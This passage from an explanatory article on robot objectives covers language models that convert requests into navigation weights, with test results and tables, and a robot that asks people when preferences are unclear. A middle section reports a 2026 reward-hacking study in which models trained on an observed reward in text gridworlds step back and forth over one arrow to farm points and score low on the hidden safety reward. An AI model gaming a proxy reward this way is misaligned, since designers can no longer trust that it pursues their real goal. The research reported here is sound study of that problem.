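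The numbers go to a policy that was trained with many different weightings, so the robot can change its behaviour without further training. The language model that writes the rules also has instructions to reject any request that conflicts with reaching the goal or avoiding collisions. This keeps bad rules out of the memory, but the robot's driving still depends on how well the policy learned to avoid collisions.

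The researchers tested the steps separately. On 70 photographs of rooms, the vision model they chose identified the type of room 98.6% of the time but found only 53.6% of the listed objects. The best of the six models found 54.2%. A rule about glass bottles is useless if the robot doesn't notice the bottles, even if the designer makes the rule a hard limit.

On 27 other scenes, they compared the weights with ones they had set by hand. The average error per weight was about 0.1 for the best language model and about 0.4 for the worst. On the weight for distance from people, the best model was off by 0.04 and the worst by 0.81, an error that can turn a request to stay well away from people into almost the opposite. Sethuraman and colleagues call their comparison a snapshot. The models dated from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better.

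Twenty-four participants rated the rules written by two language models at 6.35 and 6.08 out of 7 for how easy they were to interpret. The participants rated only text, and no robot drove with the resulting weights.

The researchers tested the driving separately on a Toyota robot in an office, a kitchen and a supermarket, with five runs for each condition. When someone asked for the greatest possible distance from people, the robot's average distance from them rose in all three places.

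| Place | Distance from people, before and after | Path length, before and after | Speed, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 1.01 m, 1.25 m | 2.82 m, 2.66 m | 0.23 m/s, 0.17 m/s |
| Kitchen | 1.42 m, 2.01 m | 3.26 m, 3.88 m | 0.24 m/s, 0.09 m/s |
| Supermarket | 0.94 m, 1.23 m | 2.31 m, 3.28 m | 0.20 m/s, 0.12 m/s |

The robot also slowed down, which nobody had requested. The slowdown is clearest in a kitchen test of efficiency, where the robot shortened its path from 3.26 m to 2.96 m but drove at 0.09 m per second. Based on average speeds, the trip took about 33 seconds, up from 14. The researchers count this as a success because they measured efficiency by path length, but a user who asks for efficiency may well want the robot to arrive sooner.

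The system is also slow to update its weights when the scene changes. Describing a scene took 9.6 seconds on average, and producing the weights took another 3.3. At 0.23 m per second, the robot covers about 3 m in that time, roughly the length of a whole test run. The policy can still react to obstacles through its own sensors, but its weights may have been chosen for a room that was empty 13 seconds ago. Sethuraman and colleagues also warn that the weights can change unexpectedly if a model misses a person or detects one who isn't there.

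### Language models as the driver

A language model can also choose the robot's movements directly. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested this by converting *AI Safety Gridworlds* into text. The prompts included the grid, the model's identity in it and the available moves, but not the goal. Each puzzle has an observed reward and a hidden one that also reflects safety. The table shows average scores on the box puzzle, where the maximum for both rewards is about 45.

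| Model | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 37.4 | 28.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 41.2 | 34.8 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 42.4 | 34.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 32.3 | 22.8 |

The hidden reward was 6 to 10 points lower for every model, which suggests that they often left the box where they couldn't retrieve it. Çağatan and Zhao don't consider this gap large compared with those in their other puzzles. The test also keeps the models from using most of their general knowledge, because they can't tell that a letter on a grid stands for something like a vase.

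Telling a model the goal helped only partly. In another puzzle, a boat earns points for crossing arrows on a circular track, and the designer wants it to complete laps. Qwen3-235B-Instruct had a hidden reward of −9.1 when the prompt left out this goal and 22.0 when the prompt included it. Qwen3-235B-Thinking reached 48.4 without being told the goal.

Smaller models trained on the observed reward learned to step back and forth over one arrow instead of completing laps, much like the robots that oscillated near their goal. For the two largest, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, the observed reward rose to about 22 while the hidden reward ended near zero. Encouraging exploration in the prompt delayed a similar failure in a different puzzle but didn't prevent it. These results show that training on a proxy objective may undo the benefit of a model's general knowledge. However, these are toy puzzles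 and none of the models was among the strongest available in 2026, so the scores don't indicate how well a current model would steer a real robot.

### When the robot can ask

Asking a person can be better than guessing or always playing safe. In the lava example, a robot that asks the designer about the weight crosses if the answer is 0 or −1 and goes round if it is −3. It scores 2, 1 or 0, an average of 1, compared with 0.67 for always crossing and 0 for always going round. Asking is worthwhile if the delay and interruption lower the score by less than 0.33 points.

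To ask, the robot has to notice that something is in doubt. The four sources differ in what they let it notice.

| Source of the preference | What could prompt a question | When the robot would fail to ask |
|---|---|---|
| The designer's situation | Plausible weights favour different routes | The robot's features can't represent the concern |
| The state of the room | The inferred preference conflicts with the task | People never had a chance to cause the damage |
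| A penalty for change | An action would put many states out of reach | The harm leaves nothing permanently changed |
| Language and vision models | A request conflicts with a stored rule, or several models disagree | The models all miss the same person or object |

Inverse reward design gives the clearest signal of what to ask, because it keeps a range of possible weights and can show which weight the decision depends on. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect such follow-up questions to be key to correcting faulty objectives. Shah and colleagues also suggest that a robot could tell Alice about conflicts and ask her what she wants. But their method produces a single best estimate, so a weight near zero can mean either that Alice doesn't care or that the room contained no evidence. The method would therefore not prompt a question about the vase that Alice never passed.

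Penalising a robot for changing its surroundings could make it check with the user before it does something irreversible, but it would also ask permission to break the eggs every time it made an omelette. Language models make it easier for the robot and the user to talk. Sethuraman and colleagues' current system lets the language model decide what to do when a new request conflicts with an old rule, and they propose asking the user instead.

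The answer can still be wrong, as it was when the remote worker in Austin told a Waymo car that a school bus had no active signals. The robot may also be asking someone other than the person affected. A designer can say how bad lava is, but only the person on the 10 m trip knows how much room she wants. At 0.5 m per second the robot reaches her in 10 seconds, so it has to ask early or slow down while it waits for her answer.
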